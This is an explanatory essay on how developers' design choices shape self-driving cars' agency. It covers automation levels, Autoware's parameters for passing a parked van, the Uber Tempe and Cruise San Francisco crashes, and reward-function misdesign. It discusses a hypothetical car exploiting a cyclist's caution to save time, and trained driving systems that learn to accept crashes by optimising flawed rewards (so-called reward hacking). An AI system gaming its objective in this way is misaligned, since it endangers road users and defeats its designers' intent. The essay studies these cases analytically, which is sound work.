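# Self-driving cars: how developers' design choices shape their agency, and where their conduct exceeds what was intended

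## What agency means for a car, and where a developer's choices enter

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all of the driving, at least under set conditions. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS. It uses cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to work out where the car is and what surrounds it, and then steers, accelerates and brakes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Other systems, including those Tesla sells to private owners, steer and brake while the owner keeps watch.

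A self-driving car has several goals, such as reaching an address, keeping clear of other people and not holding up traffic, and these often conflict. Its developers decided beforehand how it should settle most of those conflicts, through rules, numerical weights, training data and limits on where it may drive. But the car also does some things that nobody decided on. Distinguishing these from the developers' choices requires a definition of agency that suits a machine and a fair understanding of how the software selects a manoeuvre.

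### Levels of automation

The usual scale for how much of the driving a machine does has six levels. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers.

| Level | Name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human does everything |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, with help from a single automated function |
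| 2 | Partial automation | Several functions work together, but the human must stay engaged |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system, under certain conditions; the human must be ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system, under specific conditions, with no need for a human to step in |
| 5 | Full automation | The system, under all conditions |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) calls products at Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. How capable a car looks from the passenger seat does not determine which side of that division it falls on. In October 2026, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the carmaker Stellantis and the British software firm Wayve had shown hands-free, door-to-door driving in prototypes of a small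 electric Fiat and a Maserati SUV. A human supervised both cars, so this was still driver assistance.

A Level 4 car drives unaided only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times in which the developer allows the system to drive. If something breaks or the car reaches the edge of that domain, it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop. A driver-assistance system can instead hand control back to the driver.

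Driverless cars can get help from people remotely. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. An operator might confirm that a vehicle ahead is parked and that the car may go round it, but the software still chooses the path and when to move. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. SAE added terms for remote support to its standard in 2021 and clarified the boundary between Level 3 and Level 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

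### What counts as agency

Agency, in the minimal sense, is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on a representation of one's surroundings. The representation can be as simple as a list of boxes with positions, sizes and speeds.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes four levels of agency, each confined to a limited domain such as traffic. An agent with basic agency pursues goals based on representations. Nyholm's example, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that roams a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A car that follows a route to the supermarket and steers around a skip on the way has basic agency too. An agent with principled agency also follows rules about how it may pursue its goal, as when a car waits at a red light although the junction is empty and the wait lengthens the trip.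 With supervised and deferential agency, an authority can also stop the agent or take control, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel.

Responsible agency also requires the agent to understand criticism of what it did, and then either defend the act or change its behaviour. If a police officer stops a driver for crossing a solid line, the driver can explain that an ambulance needed the room. A car cannot explain itself this way, so Nyholm places automated cars at the supervised and deferential level. He compares them to a small child who can follow a parent's rules but cannot yet argue about them. He also points out that the car does not choose its own goals. The traveller sets the destination, while designers and lawmakers decide what counts as safe and legal. He therefore argues that people remain responsible for what the car does.

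Nyholm's notion of supervision covers both the person in the seat who can brake and the engineers who monitor the cars and update the software afterwards. A later update cannot protect a cyclist who is already in front of the car.

None of this implies that the car is conscious. Nyholm analyses agency by the functions a system can perform, and software can track objects, choose a path and obey a rule whether or not it feels anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do not require humanlike mental states either. They give the example of a robot that navigates a room without the sort of beliefs a person would have about it. They grade Waymo's car from 0 to 5 on four scales. It gets a 4 for autonomy, for its effect on the world (a collision cannot be undone) and for the complexity of its goals, since it balances safety, speed and comfort.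 It gets a 2 for generality because it only drives. These grades are judgements rather than measurements, but they help show how a car can be both a fairly sophisticated agent and a very narrow one.

Other papers set different conditions for agency. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes the term as often metaphorical when applied to artefacts. It also cites a 2009 account of minimal agency, in which an agent is distinct from its environment, can initiate actions there, and is guided by goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires a system to have standing intent, perceive its situation, make some appraisal of what is significant in it, select among actions under constraints, and revise after feedback. A self-driving car arguably meets all five conditions, since partial versions count, although an address that a passenger typed into a phone is a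 weak form of standing intent.

Professionals who deal with the cars also disagree about their agency. For *Autonomous cars and agency*, an interview study from Gothenburg, researchers asked eight stakeholders from various fields to work through traffic scenarios. Some of the academics, a minority of the respondents, attributed humanlike agency to the cars, reasoning that a car programmed to behave aggressively would actively cooperate with human drivers. Practitioners and public-sector respondents kept to the usual definition in information-systems research, in which technology acts passively under human control. The researchers also favoured that definition, but it fitted badly with cars that sometimes ran without direct human control, so they coined the term "limited autonomous agency" for a machine that drives itself within arm's reach of people. Eight interviews are too few to establish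 how common each view is. The respondents seem to have disagreed more about how much independence agency requires than about the cars themselves.

### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a delivery van has stopped on a street with one lane each way, and it sticks out far enough to block the lane. A human driver looks ahead, signals and goes round it. A self-driving car does the same through perception, prediction, planning and control. Commercial developers publish few of their settings, but *Avoidance module for static objects*, from the open-source driving system Autoware, lists the rules and default numbers for this situation.

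Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects. A trained network usually sorts these into types such as cars, trucks and cyclists, so developers have to choose its training data, including which vans it shows, from which angles and in what light. The network's output jitters from moment to moment, so Autoware draws a box around a van with half a metre to spare. If the van drops out of the data, the software keeps it in the list for up to two seconds. If it kept objects much longer, the car would dodge things that are no longer there. Developers also have to decide what the car should do about things the network misses. Autoware has a check, off by default, that stops the car for raw sensor reflections even if the software hasn't recognised an object in them. The developers switch it on in Autoware's *Tuning planning*, a worked example for a small vehicle on a university campus.

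The predictor estimates what other road users will do next. Autoware uses thresholds to judge whether the van will stay where it is. A vehicle that keeps up more than one metre per second for over a second counts as moving, and the module will not try to pass it. The module also will not pass a vehicle that has stood still for less than three seconds. If it is unclear whether the van is parked, the software assumes it is waiting in traffic when it is within 100 metres of a traffic light or 30 metres before a crosswalk. These thresholds are guesses about human habits, and Autoware's developers acknowledge where they fail. The module cannot get past a vehicle that has broken down in the middle of the lane, because it treats only vehicles near the edge as parked. The software also forecasts the rest of the traffic, looking three seconds ahead for vehicles in front and ten for those behind. It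 assumes that a driver behind needs two seconds to react to sudden braking.

The planner then chooses the path and speed. Autoware's target gap between the car and a parked van is one metre, which it can reduce to 70 centimetres if space is short. For a vehicle that has only paused, the minimum is 20 centimetres. Parked vehicles get more room because people open their doors and climb out.

The car can get past the van on this street only by using the oncoming lane, and one setting determines whether it may. The default allows it. The developers of the campus example restricted the car to lanes in its own direction, and with that setting it stops behind the van and stays there. They then had to reduce the negotiable margin so that the car could pass more obstacles within its own lane. They also turned off avoidance of pedestrians altogether, because the campus was full of pedestrians and the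 developers did not want the car swerving around them.

Other planners rely more on comparing alternatives. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes one that computes a path for each available lane in parallel, compares them, and refines path and speed by optimisation. In such a design, the developer's choices are largely in the cost function, a formula that gives possible actions numerical scores so that the software can trade off safety, speed, comfort and legality.

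Comfort has a price in distance even in Autoware's simpler scheme. The planner limits sideways jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, and works out how much road the swerve will need:

distance = 4 × speed × ∛(sideways shift ÷ (2 × jerk))

To shift two metres sideways at 30 km/h, the car needs about 57 metres of road at the gentle default lateral jerk of 0.2 m/s³, and about 33 metres at the permitted maximum of 1.0 m/s³. Whoever set these two values decided how early the car begins to move over, and how abruptly it may do so when it notices the van late.

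Control is the last stage, where software turns the planned path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands. Developers also set the limits on these commands. In Autoware's avoidance module, normal braking is 1 m/s² and the maximum is 1.5 m/s². A setting determines whether the car keeps braking within such limits, at the risk of not stopping short of the vehicle ahead, or ignores them, which may jolt the passengers. By default the car stays within the limits, though a separate module guards against hitting obstacles.

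Developers also choose when the software needs a human's approval. In manual mode, it proposes a path round the van and waits for an operator to approve it. In automatic mode, it proceeds without approval, but developers can set a separate policy for whether it passes ambiguous vehicles, requests approval or ignores them. Autoware's developers recommend manual mode where the sensors produce many false alarms.

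Several people shaped even this small manoeuvre. Autoware's contributors picked the defaults, the campus team overrode some of them, somebody drew the map that tells the software where the lanes are, and a traveller wanted to get to a place beyond the van. *De-Individuation of the Modern Subject in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Iapaolo, 2021) argues that driving decisions always come out of such layered interactions between people and technology, spread over different places and times, and that neither is fully autonomous. That seems right, but some of the layers can still be traced, as with the oncoming-lane setting, which is a specific line in a file.

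### Modular and end-to-end systems

This is possible because Autoware is modular. Separate components handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes on a result that an engineer can inspect. In an end-to-end system, one trained network, or a chain of networks that developers train together, turns sensor data into a path or directly into controls. A car with this kind of system may also leave 70 centimetres beside a parked van, but its code need not contain that number. The gap comes from the driving the system learned to copy, or from the rewards it received in training.

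Developers of an end-to-end system still make choices. They select the training recordings, decide what to reward, set the operational design domain, and often add hand-written checks that can block the network's output. But they lose the direct link between a choice and a particular behavior. To make the car leave more room beside parked vans, they have to change the training or add a check, then test whether anything else has changed.

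The distinction between end-to-end and modular systems is separate from whether a human supervises the car, since a company can sell an end-to-end system as driver assistance or run a modular one with no one on board.

### Telling unintended conduct from malfunction

Three questions help classify any case. Who chose what? What did the car then do? Did it pursue one of its goals in a way its designers would reject, or did it merely fail to perceive something?

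Nyholm discusses two collisions from 2016 that are examples of plain failure. In May a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had not spotted, and the man in the Tesla died. The car had carried on as its designers wanted it to on a clear road, which is how its software represented the road ahead. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible", which is the driver-assistance position. In February a Google test car had run into a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google promised to make its software better at predicting how large vehicles behave. In that case the error was in the software's prediction. A useful check in both cases is whether the designers would have approved of the manoeuvre if everything the software represented had been true. If so, the fault lies in the representation, and the car was pursuing its goals as intended.

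Suppose a car waiting behind the van detects an approaching cyclist and correctly predicts that the cyclist will brake if the car pulls out. The planner calculates that pulling out will shorten the trip without causing a collision, so the car pulls out. Its designers meant only to discourage collisions, and they would strongly object to the car using the cyclist's caution to save time. This is unintended goal-directed conduct, and only conduct of this sort amounts to agency beyond intention, because the car is pursuing its goal in a way nobody wanted. Hitting something the car never detected, by contrast, shows the limits of its sensors or training.

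Real cases are rarely easy to classify. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) quotes researchers who found that self-driving cars take a very long time to decide whether to go at four-way stops, sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, and then stop again. The cars have a goal of yielding, but they pursue it in a way that confuses everybody. This is probably a mild case of unintended conduct, though poor forecasts of what the other driver will do may explain part of it.

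Watching from the pavement will often not settle the question. A car that sits behind the van for ten minutes looks the same whether a setting bars it from the oncoming lane, it has classed the van as traffic waiting at a light, or it is waiting for an operator who has not answered. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour can easily mislead about the processes behind it. For cars, this makes logs, settings and design documents more useful than video. They also help in judging what developers "would reject". After a crash every company rejects what its car did, so what its engineers wrote beforehand is better evidence of what they were prepared to accept.

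Conduct that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. Autoware's developers found that their safety check for the neighbouring lane covered only moving vehicles, so the module sometimes failed to react when a traffic light turned green and the stationary cars there set off. The 2024 correction, published on GitHub as *fix(avoidance): improve avoidance safety check logic*, made the check include stopped vehicles unless they are parked. The developers had apparently overlooked this case, though anyone who has waited at a light could have thought of it. "Unforeseeable" should mean that no reasonable amount of thought or testing would have revealed the problem.

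Conduct is "uncontrollable" when nobody can stop, restrict or correct it, which is different from being unpredictable. Nyholm gives the example of a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its owner cannot predict what it will do next but can leave it switched off. Conduct can also be predictable but hard to control. Once an Autoware car has moved more than nine centimetres sideways to pass the van, the avoidance module will not turn back or stop for an oncoming vehicle. For those few seconds, only an operator or some other part of the software can intervene. The developers foresaw this and listed it among the module's limitations.

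## Two crashes in which cars followed written rules: Uber 2018 and Cruise 2023

When a car's software follows written rules, investigators can often trace what it did to particular lines of the specification, as they have done in detail for two crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath it. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

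### Tempe, March 2018

Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue shortly before ten at night, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at just under the 45 mph speed limit. Uber had fitted it with an automated driving system still under development, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

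To predict how other road users would move, Uber's software first sorted each object into a type (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other"). It then forecast the object's path from the usual goal of that type and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had previously detected it. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object of type "other", so it treated the object as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's type changed, the software discarded its tracking history and started again.

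| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Type assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path, and what the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the left lane |
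| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
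| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. The sensors tracked her for more than four seconds before she reached the Volvo's lane, but each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. Even when a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assigned her the wrong goal. Vehicles and bicycles in the left lane normally travel along it, so the software predicted that she would too, rather than cross into the Volvo's lane.

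About 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the Volvo's lane, and the software planned to steer round her on the right. That would have been sensible if she had been stationary, but she was walking to the right, into the planned path. The plan was no longer usable 0.3 seconds later.

Recognising Herzberg as a pedestrian might have helped, but the software never did so. It assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian. The situation was foreseeable by any reasonable standard. Uber knew that people cross roads between junctions, yet it left this out of the software. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and several operators told investigators that they routinely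 met real ones. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### The suppressed second

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally located Herzberg correctly, but it still did not brake hard. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes this to a rule Uber called action suppression. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for one second so that it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or so that the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

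Uber said it introduced the rule because it worried that false alarms would make the car take extreme manoeuvres to avoid things that were not there. Such manoeuvres are dangerous in traffic. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another driver hit the test car from behind, although the figure does not show how many followed needless braking.

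The Volvo was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the suppressed second began. It was already slowing a little for a planned right turn, and its speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during that second. At an average of about 41.9 mph, or 61.4 feet per second, it travelled roughly 61 feet (19 metres).

After that second, the car would brake as hard as the system permitted if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, even though a pedestrian's chance of survival depends heavily on the car's speed.

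Suppose the software had instead applied its maximum of 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the emergency. The speed at impact then follows from the standard formula

v² = u² − 2ad

where u is the starting speed (19.3 m/s), a is the braking and d is the distance (22.3 metres). Ignoring any lag in the brakes, the Volvo would have reached Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. But the jerk limit would have got in the way. At 5 m/s³, the braking takes more than a second to build up to its maximum, and the car would still have been doing over 30 mph. So abolishing the suppressed second would have achieved rather little unless Uber had also relaxed the limit on jerk. After the crash it did both, raising the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and letting the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

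### The missing backups

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. By December 2018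 Uber had also resolved the technical conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and arranging with Volvo which system would have priority over the brakes.

That left Vasquez to stop the car. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down in that direction. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time.

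Investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. They also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to address automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. It had no formal safety plan, and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

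Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide over the crash, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber was not charged. The Yavapai County Attorney, who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

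Civil juries can divide fault among several parties, but this criminal case had a single defendant, Vasquez, who had no say in the braking rules. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls. The term fits Vasquez only in part, because she was breaking a rule she knew about and watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed the system to depend on her in every emergency, and its first alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

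### San Francisco, October 2023

Most of what is known about the Cruise crash comes from an investigation that the company paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's behaviour. Cruise (2024) filed both with California's Public Utilities Commission, after removing many technical details as confidential. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that General Motors was also the law firm's client, and that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. That is a good reason to be cautious about the report's account of the companies' conduct. The technical findings seem more reliable, since several embarrass Cruise.

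At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph. The Nissan carried her briefly, threw her into the Cruise car's lane and stopped. Its driver later fled. The Cruise car reached the woman about 0.8 seconds after she landed. It began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

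The Cruise car tracked the Nissan and the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her, and its forecasts of their paths were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the car's own path, not what might happen if they hit each other. The car was doing about 15 mph when the woman paused in front of the Nissan, and it had reached 19 mph by the time it braked. Within a second after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car's classification and tracking of her had become intermittent.

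Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), however, argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact. The disagreement is largely about when to start measuring reaction time. Exponent started when the Nissan hit the woman, or later, which left very little time to react. A cautious driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing someone standing in front of a moving car in the next lane.

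What happened next leaves much less room for disagreement. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how serious it seemed. In this case, it could make an emergency stop and stay where it was, or make what Cruise called an outermost lane stop, pulling over out of traffic. A frontal impact with the woman should have produced the emergency stop.

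To locate the impact, the software used the last recorded positions of nearby objects. The woman was lying on the ground, and the lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. From this limited data, the software inferred that she had hit the side of the car. Its classification of her had also changed, as in the Tempe crash, but this could not affect its response to the collision because Cruise's collision rules treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

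By then the car had braked to a stop with the woman underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule was supposed to take it. But somebody had mislabelled the edge of that lane in the car's map, so the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. After less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

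A wide-angle camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because her body was resisting its movement, which made one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction that required an immediate stop. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed to any of this. It added that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

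### Stopping in place or pulling over

The car pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes the dragging as the result of a manoeuvre meant to improve safety. The term "minimal risk condition" doesn't specify where a car should stop. The Arizona executive order in force when Herzberg died, for example, calls for a "reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop.

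Cruise's rules for malfunctions show how a developer fills this in. The better a car could still drive, the more Cruise expected it to get out of other people's way. A car with a tolerable fault could finish its trip, while one with a more serious fault would pull over at the side of the road. If the main driving system partly failed, the car would slow gradually and try to get clear of places such as intersections. It would stop quickly in its lane only if the main system failed completely.

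There are good reasons for a car to pull over after a crash. A stationary car in a traffic lane at night may cause a second crash, and it can hold up an ambulance. According to Smart Cities Dive, Cruise's cars had drawn complaints for getting stranded and interfering with emergency vehicles almost from the start of service in 2022. After a minor scrape between two cars, most people would also want a human driver to pull over.

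A self-driving car has the strongest reason to stay put after contact with a person. Somebody may be under the car or against a wheel, and moving even a short distance could turn a survivable injury into a fatal one, while waiting usually only blocks a lane. After a minor collision on a fast road, however, a car that stays put may endanger its own passengers and everyone behind it.

Each response is a defensible default for some collisions, and Cruise had included both. But the software needed too little evidence before it could move the car. The car had just hit something that the software could not locate reliably, and the rules allowed a guess about the point of impact to be treated as certain. A more careful specification would have required, before any movement, positive evidence that the space under and around the car was clear.

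*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests, as another safeguard, that a car wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise had people watching remotely. In interview notes that Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. But the car started moving again 1.83 seconds after it hit the woman, so remote staff could have prevented the dragging only if the rules had made the car wait for them. Such a rule would leave cars blocking the road after many harmless contacts.

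Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) classed the behaviour as a safety defect in the software of 950 driverless systems. The company estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles altogether, which may help to explain why testing had not exposed the problem, but a large fleet would cover 100 million miles fairly quickly. Cruise updated the software and said that with the update the car would have remained stationary.

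Cruise also handled information badly after the crash, which delayed an honest public account of which rule had failed. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. In those meetings, its staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no deliberate attempt to mislead but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

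### How far either car exceeded its design

In both crashes, the sensors collected useful information, but the rules for handling it either discarded it or led to the wrong conclusion. Uber's car detected Herzberg at 350 feet and tracked her until it hit her. Cruise's car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the Nissan struck her, and its cameras captured her legs afterwards.

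Cruise's designers would have approved of the car's manoeuvre if the software's picture of the scene had been true. The company would have wanted the car to pull over if the woman had merely brushed its side and it had not yet reached the outermost lane.

Uber's case is less straightforward. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the car's behavior was also appropriate to what its software represented, since a car doesn't need to brake for a cyclist riding along the next lane. At 1.2 seconds, however, the software correctly represented something in the car's path and an imminent collision. It held back the brakes because Uber had programmed it to. Uber's designers, rather than the software, made the false assumption at this stage, which was that Vasquez would be watching.

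The Cruise car comes closer to unintended goal-directed conduct. It kept pursuing its goal of getting out of traffic while a person's body was holding back its wheels. The software had no representation of a person under the car, so it was not weighing her safety against a clear lane or using her as a means to anything, though a bystander could easily have thought a driver was trying to get away. Neither crash resembles the case of a car exploiting a cyclist's caution. On this evidence, the Uber car in Tempe showed almost no agency beyond what its developers intended, and the Cruise car in San Francisco showed slight agency of that kind at most.

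Nobody seems to have chosen the combination of rules. Uber held back emergency braking because it had an operator, then removed the second operator because a new tablet had made the work simpler, and left Volvo's automatic braking switched off because of possible radar interference. Each decision made the car more dependent on a safeguard that another decision had weakened. At Cruise, the software chose to pull over based on a doubtful estimate of the point of impact, and a wrong label on a map then prevented it from recognising that the car had no need to pull over.

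Such combinations can make a car do something that no individual engineer decided on, but that alone is a poor reason to call it agency, because the same is true of a badly wired lift. The later fixes also suggest ordinary design error. When Uber ran its revised software on the sensor data from Tempe, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than four seconds left. This was the company's own simulation of a crash that its engineers had already studied closely, so it is limited evidence of how the car would have handled the next unfamiliar situation.

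## Formulas that trade safety against speed

Uber's engineers had to define an emergency in numbers. Developers have to do the same with "safety before speed", because a planner can only compare quantities. Any moving car has some risk of causing a collision, so developers must decide how much risk to accept for each kilometre of progress. Researchers have published several formulas for making that decision, and a collision near a Californian school in January 2026 shows how much can depend on it.

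### The price of a crash in a reward function

Some developers train driving software by reinforcement learning. The software tries different actions, a reward function gives it points for the results, and it learns whatever behaviour earns the most points over a whole trip. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so much of what follows also applies to planners that minimise a cost function without any training.

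Suppose a developer awards one point per kilometre and deducts 1,000 points for a crash. A parked car scores nothing. A car that crashes once every 2,000 km earns 2,000 points and loses 1,000, so driving beats parking. If it crashed more than once per 1,000 km, it would score higher by staying parked. The developer who chose these two numbers has therefore accepted any crash rate below one per 1,000 km, perhaps without noticing.

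Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this into a general test. They compare three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the last it never leaves its parking space. They then find the probability of success, p, at which the gamble of driving scores the same as staying put:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

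For a 10 km trip under the scheme above, success scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − 1,000 = −995, and parking scores 0. Driving and parking have the same average score when the car completes 99.5 trips for every crash. That is one crash per 1,000 km driven (995 km of completed trips plus the 5 km before the crash).

Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from ten research papers, nine of which gave enough information to run the test. In seven of the nine, a trip that ended in a crash scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, so it shouldn't be held to the standards of a public road. The other two ranked the trips correctly, but even the stricter one would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate that combines police-reported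 crashes with a 37-fold increase in risk for drunk drivers, but an error in it could hardly explain a 2,000-fold difference.

A scoring formula published in 2017 with the driving simulator CARLA gave a car one point for each metre of progress and deducted two points if it ended up entirely on the pavement. For the worst possible collision damage it deducted 0.00002 points, the equivalent of a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also ended the run and took away the few points the car had for its speed. But a car that crashed halfway along its route still scored far higher than one that had stayed parked.

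A large penalty can also be misleading. The strictest formula, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, deducted at least 500 points for a collision, and more at higher speeds. It also deducted one point per second, so a car that sat still for the full two minutes lost 120. The trips were only about 40 metres long, so even 25 safe trips covered only about a kilometre.

Researchers had a reason to keep the crash penalty low. A system crashes constantly when it starts learning, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, it may correctly learn that not driving scores best, and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty in stages to its proper value. This seems a good answer, though they did not test it. Researchers mostly adjusted the numbers until the car's behaviour looked right. All eight teams that described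 their process to Knox and colleagues had used some form of trial and error.

Knox and colleagues found that formulas in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving instead of the results that make it good. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages aimless weaving, but also discourages moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

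These papers date from 2017 to 2020, and most describe cars trained in simulators, so they are poor evidence about the cars that carry passengers today, whose developers seldom publish such formulas. The mistake still matters to questions of agency. A car that learned from one of these formulas to accept crashes would be showing goal-directed conduct that its designers did not intend, but the cause would be a number they had typed in. Knox and colleagues object to the common term "reward hacking" because it implies that the system is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

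They also suggest expressing everything in money, so that developers don't have to invent their own rates for trading off minutes, fuel and injuries. Governments already do part of this. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to decide what a small reduction in the risk of death is worth. A developer who adopted that figure would at least be using one that a public body had set and defended.

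### A minimum following distance

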